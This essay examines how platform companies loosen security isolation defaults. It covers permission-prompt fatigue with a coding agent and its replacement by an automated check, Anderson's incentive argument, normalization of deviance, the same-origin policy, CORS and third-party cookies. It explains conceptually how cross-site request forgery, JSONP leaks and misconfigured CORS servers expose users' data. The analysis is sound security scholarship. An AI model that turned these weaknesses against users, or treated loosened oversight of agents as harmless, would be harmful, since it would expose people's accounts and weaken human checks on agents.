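# How commercial pressure loosens security isolation in software platforms, and what this suggests for limits on AI agents

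## Isolation defaults and why platform companies loosen them

An isolation default is a rule, in force unless someone changes it, that keeps one program, website or document from reaching another's data or powers. Operating systems, web browsers, phones and office software need such rules because they run code and open files that come from strangers. They are also platforms, meaning that outside developers build products on them, and the companies that own them decide how strict the defaults are. Those companies have often relaxed them. Microsoft let Office documents carry macros, which are small programs that run inside a document, and let web pages run ActiveX controls, which are components with much the same powers as any other Windows program. Companies that sell AI agents, which are AI models that take actions through tools such as a browser or a command line, now make similar choices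 about what an agent can reach by default.

A phone's operating system runs a photo-editing app in a sandbox, a restricted environment without access to the rest of the machine. The app can store its own settings but cannot open the owner's text messages or a banking app's files. Under the principle of least privilege, a program should hold only the powers its task requires, so an app retouching one picture should get that picture and nothing more. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) sets out this principle and that of fail-safe defaults, under which a program has no access until someone grants it. If the app's developer wants access to the whole photo library, the phone displays a permission prompt, which asks the user to allow something the app cannot do by default. The phone maker can loosen these restrictions by widening the sandbox, giving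 apps the whole photo library without a prompt, or using a single prompt for photos, contacts and location.

Prompts also become less effective with repetition, because people who see them often begin approving them unread, a habit known as prompt fatigue. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's programming agent approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of those requests were probably harmless, so the company also paid for an experiment with 1,053 testers who thought they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a plainly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more prompts. Anthropic published the result to justify replacing most prompts with an automated check. The testers also had no projects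 of their own at risk, which may have made them careless, but the stakes were just as low early in a session, so they cannot explain the decline.

Older evidence points the same way. In *Trained to accept?*, Böhme and Köpsell showed variants of a consent dialog to 80,000 users of an online privacy tool and concluded that people seemed to have learned, presumably from software license agreements, to accept such dialogs blindly. But in a more recent field experiment, *Designing Consent*, Farronato, Fradkin and Lin (2025) showed cookie banners to people browsing over a week, up to once every ten minutes for half of them and up to once an hour for the rest. They found no significant difference in what the two groups chose, perhaps because the habit had formed before the experiment began.

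### Why the default matters more than the option

When a company relaxes a default but leaves the strict setting in a menu, few people look for it. The best figures come from a related area, multi-factor sign-in, which requires a second proof of identity, such as a code on a phone, in addition to a password. Microsoft had offered it to organizations for years and promoted it heavily, but *Introducing security defaults* (Weinert, 2020) reported that, by the most optimistic measure, only about 9% of those organizations' users ever encountered it. Microsoft then turned it on by default for more than 60,000 new customer accounts, each covering a whole organization, and over 5,000 existing accounts opted in. A few hundred opted out, mostly to use finer controls. Microsoft later reported that more than 30 million organizations had these defaults and that they had 80% less account compromise than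 its customers overall. The defaults may not explain all of that difference, because organizations that keep them may also differ from the others in size and in how attractive they are to thieves.

Google's experience was similar. In January 2018, fewer than 10% of active Google accounts used optional two-step verification, according to CyberScoop's *Less than 10 percent of Google users turn on two-factor authentication*. By February 2022, Google had turned it on automatically for over 150 million people, and *Making you safer with 2SV* (Kim, 2022) reported a 50% drop in compromised accounts among them.

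Defaults also apply to people who misunderstand them. In the cookie experiment, closing the banner without choosing was the second most common response during ordinary browsing. Most American websites treat closing the banner as accepting cookies, but 52.2% of participants believed it meant rejecting them. So when a company turns a strict rule into an optional setting, it in practice removes the rule for most users, including some who think it still applies.

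### Ross Anderson's argument

The standard economic explanation for why a company would loosen the isolation that protects its own customers comes from the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson. In *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), he argued that insecurity results from bad incentives at least as much as from bad engineering.

Anderson started from three features of software markets. An operating system is worth more to each user the more other people use it (a network effect). The first copy of a program may cost millions to make and the next almost nothing, so price competition would push the price toward zero, and sellers need another way to keep customers. Switching is also hard, because a customer who leaves has to replace software and learn new habits. All three favor large firms and together tend to produce markets in which one firm takes nearly everything, so being early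 matters enormously.

Growth in turn depends on complementors, the outside firms and developers whose products make a platform more valuable. Anderson's example is the contest between the PC and the Macintosh. Once developers believed that the PC would outsell the Macintosh, they wrote for it first, and the larger stock of software brought in more buyers, which attracted more developers. The PC was also easier for developers to work with, which helped. A platform owner in such a race will work even harder to attract developers than to attract users.

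Strict security makes developers' work harder. A program that can access only its own files takes more effort to write than one that can access everything, and it breaks more often when something changes. In Anderson's words, "mandatory security would subtract value." Windows 95 and 98 shipped with little or no security support. Windows NT had access controls, but most applications ran with administrator privilege, which let them change anything on the machine and often made the controls irrelevant. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* similarly calls sandboxes for AI agents safe but "high-maintenance," since each new capability needs configuring.

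Finally, users bear most of the damage and cleanup from break-ins, so the platform owner has less reason to weigh that harm against the benefit of extra developers. Anderson's evidence that who bears the loss affects security comes from bank fraud. In the United States, a bank that disputed a customer's complaint about a cash machine had to prove the customer wrong. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks in those three countries grew careless and suffered much more fraud than American banks, even though American banks spent less on security.

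Together, the steps make it sensible to release an insecure product early and fix it later. Anderson summed up this approach as "we'll ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3." He thought it was perfectly rational in this kind of market, though cynics blamed it on Bill Gates's character.

The bank comparison is good evidence for the step about liability, but the evidence for the step about developers is weaker. Anderson cited the design of Windows and Andrew Odlyzko's observation that Microsoft and the internet both succeeded by appealing to developers. He cited no record of Microsoft's own reasons, and Windows could have turned out the same if its engineers had left the controls weak to keep old programs running.

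Anderson and Moore later argued, in their survey *The Economics of Information Security*, that platform companies provide too little protection while they are growing and then, once dominant, may add more than users need, designed to lock them in. Anderson had already described printers that checked for the manufacturer's own toner cartridges and quietly dropped to a quarter of their resolution when they found a competitor's. Anderson and Moore's larger example was Trusted Computing, an industry scheme that could have moved control over a file from the computer's owner to the file's creator. They also cited security technology that tied cable television operators in the United States to their set-top box suppliers and seriously harmed innovation. Arce (2022) described the same practice among cloud companies, which use cryptography and tamper-resistance to make it harder for customers to move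 their data elsewhere. A platform that tightens its rules is therefore not necessarily putting safety first, because the new rules may keep out attackers, competitors or both.

### A worked example

As an invented example, suppose a platform has 100 million users, each worth $20 a year to its owner. A looser default would lead developers to make new apps, which would attract 5% more users, worth $100 million a year. It would also cause an expected $300 million a year in harm through theft, fraud and repairs. The company would bear 10% of that, or $30 million, in refunds and support calls. It would therefore gain $70 million a year from loosening the default, while other people would lose $270 million.

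Greater liability or the loss of existing users could change the decision. If the company had to bear more than a third of the harm, its share would exceed the $100 million it gains. If 3% of the original users left because they no longer felt safe, the company would lose another $60 million and still come out $10 million ahead. If 4% left, it would have a net loss of $10 million.

| Share of harm the company bears | Users who leave | Gain from new users | Cost of harm | Cost of departures | Net result |
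|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | none | $100m | $30m | $0 | +$70m |
| One third | none | $100m | $100m | $0 | $0 |
| 10% | 3% | $100m | $30m | $60m | +$10m |
| 10% | 4% | $100m | $30m | $80m | −$10m |

In general, loosening pays as long as V(g − d) is greater than sH, where V is the yearly value of the existing users, g and d are the users gained and lost as proportions of existing users, H is the total harm and s is the company's share of it. Losing users and bearing part of the harm both reduce the profit from loosening. If 3% of users leave, loosening stops paying once the company bears a little over 13% of the harm, compared with a third if nobody leaves.

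The example leaves out the value of the new apps to their users. If that value exceeded $200 million a year, the looser default would be a net gain for society, though not for the people who were robbed.

### When competition strengthens security

*Cybersecurity and Platform Competition* (Arce, 2019) treats security as one of the things users consider when choosing a platform, so a company that neglects it can lose them to a rival. Arce kept Anderson's assumptions about network effects and costs and asked when two platforms could coexist.

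Each platform in the model has a security level p, the probability that it withstands an attack. A user's expected benefit is p times the platform's value if it withstands an attack, plus (1 − p) times its lower value if it doesn't. Lower security therefore reduces the expected value of everything else the platform offers, including its apps. Each company's revenue depends on its number of users, and it pays c for each unit of security. Both platforms survive if no user would gain by switching, neither company could profit by adjusting its security to win one more user, and neither makes a loss.

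Under these conditions each platform's security rises with its rival's. A flaw in a very popular platform also exposes all of its users at once, and Arce concluded that a smaller competitor, such as Apple's operating system or Linux competing with Windows, has to use security as a selling point. However, p cannot exceed the company's earnings divided by c, or the company loses money. Arce thought that Linux, as a nonprofit project, could go further than Apple in competing on security.

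The model uses no data, and it has only two platforms and a fixed number of users, none of whom may use both. A more serious problem is that its users respond to the true value of p, which Anderson and Moore doubted real users can do. They described software as a market for lemons, in which buyers cannot tell good products from bad and so will not pay extra for the good ones. Users cannot leave over a weakness they do not know about, so the 3% or 4% in the worked example would leave only after a scandal or after a competitor had advertised the problem.

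Users can also leave because security is too strict, so competition for them can favor weaker settings. According to CyberScoop, a Google engineer said in 2018 that the company had not made two-factor sign-in the default because it feared the inconvenience would drive people away.

Other research is divided on whether competition improves security. Anderson and Moore cited work by Arora and colleagues showing that competition between software companies hastens the release of patches. But Brolley, Cimon and Riordan (2020), in *Efficient Cyber Risk*, modeled companies that provide financial market infrastructure and found that competition lowered both fees and security spending, and could leave clients more vulnerable than a monopoly would. Competition probably helps where customers can see differences in security and care about them more than about price or convenience, but those conditions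 are hard to meet for a default buried in a settings menu.

### Normalization of deviance

Everyone in these models knows the risk, and they disagree only about who should bear it. In *System Effects*, the sociologist Diane Vaughan described organizations that stop seeing the risk. She called this process normalization of deviance, in which breaking a safety rule comes to seem normal because no disaster has followed.

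The original case is the space shuttle *Challenger*. Rubber seals called O-rings kept hot gas from escaping through the joints of the booster rockets, and on several flights they had come back eroded. Engineers would apply a fix, the next flight would show less damage or none, and they would conclude that they understood the problem. Some warnings looked like one-time events, and others came so often that they looked like ordinary wear. Every safe return strengthened the belief that the seals were an acceptable risk. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* recounts that NASA launched at 36°F on January 28, 1986, although engineers at the company that made the boosters had advised against flying below 53°F. The shuttle broke up 73 seconds into the flight, and all seven people aboard died.

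Vaughan told Davies (1996), in *Risk in the rules*, that the supposed safety violations turned out to be "actions completely consistent with NASA rules," although Vaughan had expected to find managers breaking the rules to keep to the schedule. The rules had changed along with the engineers' sense of what was normal. Seventeen years after the *Challenger* disaster, the shuttle *Columbia* was lost after a piece of foam struck its wing. Foam, too, had been falling off for years without disaster.

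A software company can slide in the same way. It relaxes a default, a quiet year follows, and its engineers take the quiet as proof that the change was safe, though attackers may not have noticed it yet. In the worked example, a company that bore all $300 million of the harm would keep the strict default. But if quiet years had convinced its engineers that the harm was only $50 million, they would expect a $50 million profit from loosening it and would instead lose $200 million. Making the company liable corrects the problem in Anderson's account, but correcting the engineers' misjudgment takes someone with the independence and budget to test whether they are right. NASA's internal safety office lacked these because it got its money from the agency it was supposed to check.

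The two explanations still overlap. Vaughan wrote of a "culture of production" at NASA, in which meeting deadlines helped secure each year's funding from Congress. The agency did ground the shuttle for faults that plainly threatened it, such as a cracked fuel duct, but it lacked the time and money to study ambiguous ones fully. A software company under pressure to release a product is likely to cut back on investigating ambiguous faults too.

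### Telling commercial pressure from other causes

Most loosened defaults make money for somebody, so profit alone is weak evidence that commercial pressure caused the change. Four kinds of evidence help show whether it did.

The most direct evidence of a commercial motive is a stated reason or an internal document. An email in which managers discuss losing developers to a competitor is stronger evidence than a blog post, because companies write blog posts to please customers. Timing is less direct. If a company drops a rule soon after a rival does, or shortly before an important launch, competition becomes a more likely motive, although launches are so frequent in this industry that some will coincide with rule changes by chance. Who benefited also matters, since a change that helped advertisers or app makers but not ordinary users is hard to explain as a convenience for users. If users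 wanted the change too, the benefits fit several explanations.

Platform companies may also have loosened isolation for reasons other than commercial pressure. The strict rule may have been so awkward that people could not do legitimate work (usability), or it may have stopped older programs from running (compatibility). Under competition law, a regulator may require a platform owner to give outside companies the same access as its own products. The designers may have failed to foresee the danger, or have grown used to it in the way Vaughan described. Usability and compatibility are the hardest to separate from commercial pressure, because a product that is annoying to use or breaks old software also loses customers.

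The evidence on Google's delay over two-factor sign-in only weakly supports a commercial explanation. An engineer speaking at a conference attributed the delay to the risk of losing users, which is a worry about usability as well as business, and nothing in the account links the decision to a rival's move. When Google did change course, it switched the second step on for ordinary users but made it compulsory for over two million YouTube creators, as Kim reported. This difference slightly favors the commercial explanation, because people who earn their living on a platform are unlikely to leave over an extra step at sign-in. But Google could also have been stricter with creators because their accounts are more tempting to steal.

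## The browser's same-origin policy and its exceptions, from 1995 to CORS

Web browsers run scripts from strangers on almost every page, and they also hold the cookies that keep people signed in to their bank or email. A cookie is a small piece of data that a site stores in the browser and receives back with later requests. The same-origin policy keeps strangers' scripts away from those accounts. By default, it prevents a script from one origin from reading another origin's data. An origin is the combination of protocol, host name and port. Ruderman's *The Same Origin Policy* dates the policy to Netscape Navigator 2.0. That was also the first browser to run JavaScript, the language of most web scripts.

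The table applies the rule to a script on the page `http://store.company.com/dir/page.html`.

| Other address | Same origin? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| `http://store.company.com/dir2/other.html` | Yes | Only the path differs |
| `https://store.company.com/dir/page.html` | No | Different protocol |
| `http://store.company.com:81/dir/page.html` | No | Different port |
| `http://news.company.com/dir/page.html` | No | Different host |
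| `http://company.com/dir/page.html` | No | Different host |

The same-origin policy ignores a URL's path, so it does not isolate students' pages from one another when a university puts them all on one host.

### What the policy stops

Gmail's page loads a script that fetches the user's messages. Google's server identifies the user by a cookie that the browser attaches to the request, and the browser may attach that cookie even when another site's script makes the request. Educated Guesswork's *Understanding The Web Security Model, Part IV* explains that without the same-origin policy, a hostile page could make the same requests and read the user's mail. Leaving the cookie off would solve only part of the problem, because an employee's browser can also reach servers behind the company's firewall, and some of those send data to anyone who can connect.

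The same-origin policy has always let a page send requests to other sites. A page can display another site's images, link to it and submit forms to it, but the page's scripts cannot read the responses. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which publishes web standards, explains in *Same Origin Policy* that a ban on sending these requests would also ban links to other sites.

A request can do damage even if the attacker never sees the response. In cross-site request forgery, a hostile page makes a visitor's browser submit a form to another site, such as a bank, and the browser attaches the bank's cookie. The bank may then transfer money as if the customer had asked for it. Sites usually protect themselves by putting a secret random value in their forms and rejecting any form that comes back without it. The hostile page cannot supply the value, because the same-origin policy stops it from reading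 the bank's form. So a site that lets other sites read its pages can also lose its protection against forged requests.

### Early exceptions

Brendan Eich invented JavaScript at Netscape in 1995, when the company was competing with Microsoft to become the platform that web developers wrote for. In *The Same-Origin Saga*, Eich (2012) recalled creating the same-origin policy "under duress" for Netscape 2, 3 and 4. The phrase suggests deadlines or rushed repairs, but it doesn't show that competition weakened the policy.

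Some developers disliked the policy from the start. The blog post *Lessons in history* (2012) reproduces a programming text from the Navigator 3.0 period that calls it "particularly draconian." The policy kept the text's writer from publishing a web-based debugger for other developers and from writing a script that followed links from site to site. Netscape had an alternative called data tainting, which users could switch on in Navigator 3.0. It let scripts read private data, but the browser marked the data and asked the user before sending it to a server that didn't already own it. The writer hoped that Navigator 4.0 would make data tainting the default, but this never happened. The post points out that a malicious script could still have revealed what it observed about the marked data. For example, it might read a bank balance and then request one of two pictures from the attacker's server,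 depending on whether the balance was above $10,000.

Navigator 3.0 also let pages load script files from other sites, and this exception had larger consequences. The browser runs such a file with the powers of the page that includes it, so an advertising company's script on a newspaper's page can read and change anything on that page. Advertisers benefit because they can update their code without asking each publisher to edit its pages. Linux Today's *Netscape Communicator JavaScript used to bypass cookie settings* describes an early example. A reader had set the browser to accept cookies only from the site on display, but a news page included a script from the advertising company DoubleClick, which let through a DoubleClick cookie, the kind advertisers use to follow people between sites. The case shows that advertisers used the exception early, but it does not establish that Netscape created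 the exception for them.

Companies that spread one service over several hosts needed pages on those hosts to interact, and a setting called `document.domain` allowed this. In Ruderman's example, a page on `store.company.com` sets its domain to `company.com` and then passes the origin check with a page on `company.com`. It cannot set its domain to `othercompany.com`. The setting can expose a well-maintained online store to attacks through a neglected forum on a neighboring host, because anyone who breaks into the forum can then reach the store's pages.

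Microsoft's Internet Explorer added trust zones, which sorted sites by how much the user or employer trusted them. Pages from two sites in a highly trusted zone, such as a company's internal network, could read each other's data. This probably served corporate customers whose internal applications ran on several servers. It also let an attacker who controlled one internal site read the others through employees' browsers.

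### JSONP

By 2005, developers wanted to build mash-ups, pages that combine data from several sites, such as apartment listings on a map. In *Remote JSON* (2005), the programmer Bob Ippolito conceded that the same-origin policy was "not a terrible idea, for security reasons," but complained that it made this kind of development "suck." A developer could have the page's own server fetch the data and pass it on, but that added delay and used bandwidth twice. Ippolito instead promoted JSONP, which used the old exception for script files.

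Suppose a page needs the temperature from a weather service. It defines a function called `temperatureReady` and then loads a script from the service, giving the function's name in the address. The service replies with a line of code such as `temperatureReady({"temperature": "25"})`. The browser runs that line as part of the page, passing the temperature to the function.

The page's developer must trust the weather service completely, because the service could send back any code, including code that steals the page's cookies. If the service's data is private, that data is also at risk, since any site can load the same script and the browser may attach the user's cookie. *Client Side Cross-Domain Security*, by the Microsoft manager Dutta (2008), describes a flaw of this kind that Gmail had in 2007. A hostile site could obtain a signed-in user's contact list because Gmail checked the user's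 cookie but not which page had made the request.

Large companies adopted the method anyway. Eleven days after Ippolito's post, Willison (2005) reported in *JSON and Yahoo!'s JavaScript APIs* that nearly all of Yahoo's data services now supported script callbacks, and called it "a Really Big Deal" because scripts anywhere on the web could use them. Google, Twitter and LinkedIn also offered JSONP. Browser companies didn't have to relax any rules, since the exception was already about nine years old.

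### Flash policy files

Flash, a browser plug-in for animation and video, allowed cross-site reading but gave sites some control over who could read their data. A site that wanted to share data placed a file called `crossdomain.xml` on its server, listing the sites it trusted. Before a Flash program could read anything from that server, the plug-in downloaded the file and checked that it listed the site the program came from. If a server had no such file, the plug-in blocked the read.

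An asterisk in the file admitted every site, which was harmless for a public weather report. But Flash requests carried the user's cookies, so an asterisk on a site with accounts let any page read whatever a signed-in visitor could read. Flickr, the photo-sharing service, once had such a file on its main site. When a developer reported the problem, Flickr moved its data service to a separate host and kept the asterisk only there.

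*The State of the Cross-domain Nation*, a 2011 paper by Lekies, Johns and Tighzert, measured how common the mistake was. The researchers crawled the million most popular sites in the Alexa ranking and other domains that received those sites' login forms, 1,093,127 in all. They found 82,052 valid Flash policies, of which 31,011, more than a third, allowed access from any domain. Since a site without accounts could safely have an open policy, they also looked for password fields and links to login pages. They found these on 15,060 of the sites with open policies, which is nearly half of them and more than 1% of all the sites crawled.

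The figure is an estimate, because a login page does not prove that the open server held private data. But the researchers built a working attack on an image-hosting site that ranked among the thousand most popular in the world. If a signed-in user visited the attacker's page, an invisible Flash program could make all of that user's private photos public. The site's operators fixed the flaw after the researchers reported it. The researchers were surprised to find that operators of popular sites were no more careful than those of obscure ones.

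A policy that named specific sites also carried some risk, because a break-in at a trusted site could spread to every site that trusted it. The social networking service Ning appeared in 1,188 policies.

### How CORS works

Cross-origin resource sharing, or CORS, built the same idea into the browser. The server specifies which origins may read its response, and the browser enforces this. The first draft dates from 2005, and the major browsers began supporting CORS in 2009.

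Suppose a customer is signed in to a bank at `https://bank.example` and uses a tax-preparation site at `https://tax.example` that imports bank statements. A script on the tax site requests the statements and sets the request to include credentials, meaning cookies or other proof of identity. The browser sends the request with the bank's cookie and adds a line reading `Origin: https://tax.example`. The script cannot change that line, so the bank can rely on it to identify the requesting site.

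If the bank approves, it returns the statements with two more lines, `Access-Control-Allow-Origin: https://tax.example` and `Access-Control-Allow-Credentials: true`. The browser checks that the approved origin matches the one that made the request, then passes the statements to the script. If either line is missing, the browser withholds the statements from the script, even though it has already received them. A bank that has not adopted CORS does not send these lines, so scripts from other sites still cannot read its data.

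If a script on the tax site asked the bank to delete a statement, withholding the bank's answer would not prevent the deletion. So before an unusual request like this, the browser sends a preflight, a preliminary request that carries no cookie and describes the intended request. The browser sends the real request only if the bank's server allows it. The browser can store this permission, for 42 hours in one example from W3C's *Access Control for Cross-Site Requests* (2008). Ordinary reads and form submissions need no preflight, because pages could already send those before CORS existed.

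The next table shows how the browser treats different answers when a hostile site, `https://evil.example`, asks for the statements using the customer's cookie.

| Approved origin in the bank's answer | Credentials allowed? | Can the hostile site read the statements? |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | No |
| `https://tax.example` | Yes | No |
| `*` (everyone) | Yes | No, because browsers reject this combination |
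| `https://evil.example`, copied from the request | Yes | Yes |

In the last row, the bank's server copies whatever origin appears in the request into its response, so it approves both the tax site and the hostile site. The browser finds a match every time. The same-origin policy therefore no longer stops any page the customer visits from reading the statements, or anything else on this server that the customer's cookie unlocks.

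### Microsoft's objections

Engineers from Opera, Google, Mozilla and Apple had the most influence on the W3C proposal. Microsoft built a simpler alternative for Internet Explorer 8 called XDomainRequest, which sent no cookies and was meant for public data. Chris Wilson of Microsoft acknowledged that the W3C design could do more, but said it was more complex and more open to attack.

In a paper that Microsoft sent to the working group in June 2008, Dutta argued in detail against the W3C design. Site owners using Flash had already opened their servers to everyone by mistake, and the W3C design allowed the same asterisk. If requests also carried cookies, one such mistake would expose private accounts. Even a careful bank would be at risk if it trusted a tax site and an attacker found a flaw in that site. Dutta also objected to letting scripts send new kinds of requests to servers that did not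 expect them, and to extending XMLHttpRequest, a browser feature with a long record of security bugs. Dutta argued that sites could instead exchange private data between their own servers, or by passing messages between windows in the browser.

Two days after the paper reached the mailing list, Jonas Sicking of Mozilla argued in *Re: Need PDF of MS' input* (2008) that developers would move private data between sites whether or not browsers gave them a safe way to do it. Many sites already asked users for their passwords to other sites and signed in on their behalf, which taught people to hand out passwords. Others would keep using JSONP script files, despite the trust they required. Under the W3C design, nothing changed for a server until it opted in. Sicking also suggested a compromise that would forbid the asterisk whenever a request carried cookies, and the September 2008 draft limited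 the asterisk to requests without credentials.

The comparison with JSONP, the method many developers were using, favors Sicking because CORS was safer. *Security Considerations*, draft text from 2012 for the CORS standard, explains that CORS gives a page another site's data, whereas JSONP makes the page run another site's code. But the draft also says that a flaw in the requesting site could do more damage under CORS than with exchanges between servers, the method Microsoft recommended, because an attacker could use the visitor's browser to reach the other site's data.

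Both sides had business interests. Dutta quoted a February 2008 chat in which Ian Hickson of Google gave a reason for including cookies: "if we don't have them, we (Google) basically can't use xhr," meaning XMLHttpRequest. The blog post *IE8 XDomainRequest conspiracy theory* (2008) half-jokingly suggested that Microsoft was trying to force its own design on the W3C and rival browsers. But engineers at IBM and HP also preferred Microsoft's approach on security grounds.

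### How sites configured CORS

A decade later, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2018), in *We Still Don't Have Secure Cross-Domain Requests*, tested how site owners were using CORS. They collected 97,199,966 subdomains of the 50,000 most popular sites from a database of internet addresses. They sent each subdomain requests labelled as coming from various origins, including some that a securely configured server should reject, and recorded which origins it accepted. CORS was in use on 481,589 subdomains and insecurely configured on 132,476 of them (27.5%).

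Many of those configurations were dangerous only when combined with another weakness. For example, 17.5% of the subdomains using CORS trusted every other subdomain of the same site, which is a problem if one of them has a flaw. An overlapping 12.7% offered encrypted pages but trusted the unencrypted version of their own site. FedEx was one of these, and the researchers showed in a test that someone able to tamper with a customer's network traffic could read the customer's address and credit card details.

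The share of servers that trusted sites an attacker could control, 10.4%, is a better measure of mistakes that could be exploited more directly. Some of these servers, 3.3% of the total, copied back any origin, as in the table's last row. Others checked the origin incorrectly. For example, a server meant to trust `example.com` might accept any name ending in those letters, including `attackexample.com`, which anyone could register. Unlike Lekies and colleagues, Chen and colleagues did not limit their count to sites with logins, so some of these servers may have held only public data.

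The design of CORS contributed to these errors. A server can name only one approved origin in each response, so a company with three partner sites has to write code that checks the origin of each request and changes the response to match. Chen and colleagues traced this limit to January 2009, when demand from developers or competition between browsers led some browser companies to release CORS while the W3C was still revising it. A 2010 draft specified lists of origins, but no browser ever supported them.

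Developers also got around the ban on combining the asterisk with cookies. When given this forbidden setting, eight of 11 popular packages for adding CORS to a website copied each request's origin back into the response. This removed the error but gave every origin access to the site.

Sicking's assurance that CORS would send no new kinds of requests without the server's consent did not fully hold either. The finished version let scripts control parts of a request that browsers had previously kept fixed. This let Chen and colleagues change a user's profile picture on the Chinese shopping site JD.com and, in their own test network, take control of a vulnerable server behind a firewall. They proposed a preflight for every request a script could customize. The standard's editors declined because this might break existing sites, and instead adopted narrower limits on what scripts could send.

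### Later tightening

Browsers have also become stricter. In January 2018, researchers disclosed Spectre, a family of processor flaws that could let a script read another site's data if the browser kept that data in the same process (a running program with its own memory). Google responded by turning on site isolation in Chrome, which puts different sites in separate processes. Google accepted higher memory use in exchange for stronger separation.

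The old `document.domain` setting made it hard for browsers to give each origin its own process. Two hosts under `company.com` could use it to merge their origins at any moment, so the browser had to keep them in the same process. Chrome has since disabled the setting by default, although sites can still opt back in.

A newer restriction covers requests from public websites to devices in the user's home or office. According to MDN's *Local network access*, a hostile page could use such requests to change a router's settings and send the household's traffic to fake sites. This is easier because many people never change their router's default password. Google first tried a rule called Private Network Access. Chrome 94 blocked these requests from unencrypted public sites, according to Chrome for Developers' *The Private Network Access (PNA) for non-secure contexts deprecation trial is ending*.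 The wider plan required each local device to give permission through a CORS preflight, but that caused compatibility problems. The newer rule, Local Network Access, makes the browser ask the user for permission.

Commercial tracking seems to have sped up the change. In June 2025, researchers revealed that Meta and Yandex had been tracking hundreds of millions of Android users through a connection that browsers left open. *Local Network Access Standard* (van Ieperen, 2026) describes how tracking scripts on ordinary websites contacted the companies' own apps, such as Instagram, on the same phone. The companies could then link a person's browsing to a more lasting identity, even after the person cleared their cookies. Both companies stopped soon after the disclosure. Within days, Chrome for Developers (2025) announced that people could try the new permission prompt in Chrome 138. By December,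 according to Esri's *What to know about new permission prompt for Google Chrome 142* (2025), it was a standard feature of Chrome 142 and Edge 143. Mozilla planned to introduce it gradually, starting with Firefox 147, but only for users who had switched from the default privacy setting to Strict.

The prompt may not work well. Van Ieperen examined 45,000 websites and found many requests to local devices, mostly caused by bot-detection scripts, developers' mistakes, or sites trying to reach their own apps. Prompts will therefore appear on pages where users see no reason for them, and van Ieperen warned that this could cause prompt fatigue.

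### Commercial erosion or orderly extension?

CORS looks more like an orderly extension of the default than an erosion of it. Servers that never opted in kept nearly all their old protection, although CORS allowed new kinds of requests, which Chen and colleagues exploited. Developers needed the feature, and Ippolito asked for a way around the rule years before browser companies provided one. Educated Guesswork describes this as a common pattern on the web, where people find a clumsy way to do something and browser designers later build a safer one. Without CORS, sites would still have shared data through JSONP and password sharing, which were already in use.

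Commercial pressure affected when CORS arrived and how much it allowed. Hickson's remark is direct evidence that Google wanted cookies included for its own products. The early releases in 2009 are weaker evidence of commercial pressure, because Chen and colleagues cited developers' demands as well as competition. Flash had offered cross-site reading before browsers did, and Microsoft's rival plug-in, Silverlight, copied the approach and accepted Flash's policy files. Browser companies therefore had reason to fear that developers would build on plug-ins instead.

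CORS also left the decision to the site that holds the data, whereas the platform owner in Anderson's account decides for everyone. Leaving it to the site helps when the site itself would suffer from a leak, as a bank would. But users still bear much of the harm, and developers save work by having the server copy back whatever origin a request names. That may help explain why so many servers were open to unknown origins even though the browser's default was strict.

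The exception for script files is a better example of commercial pressure loosening isolation. It lets a publisher earn money by giving an advertising company full access to a page without asking the reader. It has also lasted far longer than `document.domain`, probably because so much of the web, including its advertising, depends on it.

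## Third-party cookies and the advertising business

An advertising company can follow a newspaper's readers to other sites with just a picture on the newspaper's page, and no script, as long as the browser accepts a cookie along with the picture.

A web server does not, on its own, link one request to the next, so an online shop would lose a customer's basket at every click. Netscape introduced cookies in 1994 to solve this problem for one of its customers, according to *HTTP Cookies* (Kristol, 2001), a history by the Bell Labs engineer who co-edited the first cookie standard. A cookie often holds just a number that identifies the browser. When a page includes pictures from other companies' servers, those servers can also send cookies, which are called third-party cookies.

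Suppose that a newspaper, `news.example`, and a shoe shop, `shoes.example`, both carry ads from `ads.example`.

1. On Monday, someone opens an article about knee pain on `news.example`. The page tells the browser to fetch a picture from `ads.example`.
2. The browser requests the picture. The request also reveals which article the person is reading.
3. `ads.example` finds no cookie in the request, so it sends one, `id=7341`, along with the picture. In its own records, it notes that visitor 7341 read about knee pain.
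4. On Tuesday, the same person looks at running shoes on `shoes.example`, which also tells the browser to fetch a picture from `ads.example`.
5. The browser requests the picture and returns the cookie `id=7341`.
6. `ads.example` adds the shoes to visitor 7341's record and chooses an ad for knee braces.

The same-origin policy doesn't prevent this, because `ads.example` reads only its own cookie. The record has no name attached at first, but if the person buys shoes, the shop could pass their name to the advertising company.

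If the browser refused third-party cookies, the ads would still appear, but `ads.example` would have no cookie to identify the person on Tuesday. A browser can also partition cookies, which means keeping a separate set for each site the person visits. `ads.example` would then have one number for the person at the newspaper and another at the shop.

### The 1997 standard

In December 1995, the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an open organization that writes internet standards, formed a small group to agree on a standard for cookies. Kristol led it, and its members included Lou Montulli, who had designed Netscape's cookies. By February 1996, the group had identified third-party cookies as a threat to privacy. Its members barely knew about advertising networks, but Koen Holtman, a Dutch member, had worked out that a company could use these cookies to build profiles of people, and warned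 that Europeans would object.

The IETF published the standard, RFC 2109, in February 1997. It required browsers to refuse third-party cookies by default, though they could offer a setting to accept them.

In March, Dwight Merriman of the advertising company DoubleClick asked the IETF to change the rule. Merriman (1997) argued that it amounted to a ban because "99% of the population will see no reason to change the default." Advertising networks used cookies to count how many people saw an ad, to stop showing it to someone who had seen it often enough, and to match ads to people's interests. A ban would prevent all three. Merriman was probably right that few people would change the default. Kristol cites a later count, covering more than a billion page views, in which users rejected fewer than 1% of cookies.

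Hedlund (1997), who had taken notes for the group, replied that its members had fully intended to block third-party cookies unless users chose otherwise. DoubleClick had built its business on "a loophole in the original cookie draft," and Hedlund called it deplorable to ask to change an agreed standard for commercial gain.

Microsoft's Yaron Goland objected on behalf of browser makers. The standard also required browsers to tell users more about cookies, and Goland (1997) predicted that confused users would phone the browser's maker, which would have to pay for the calls. Goland accused the rule's supporters of using the standards process to get what they could not get through the market. Goland also argued that the default would not protect privacy, because advertising companies would have websites relay the same information through the sites' own servers. Goland expected this to roughly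 double small sites' costs per transaction. Kristol answered that the standard did not prevent DoubleClick's practice, since users could still allow it.

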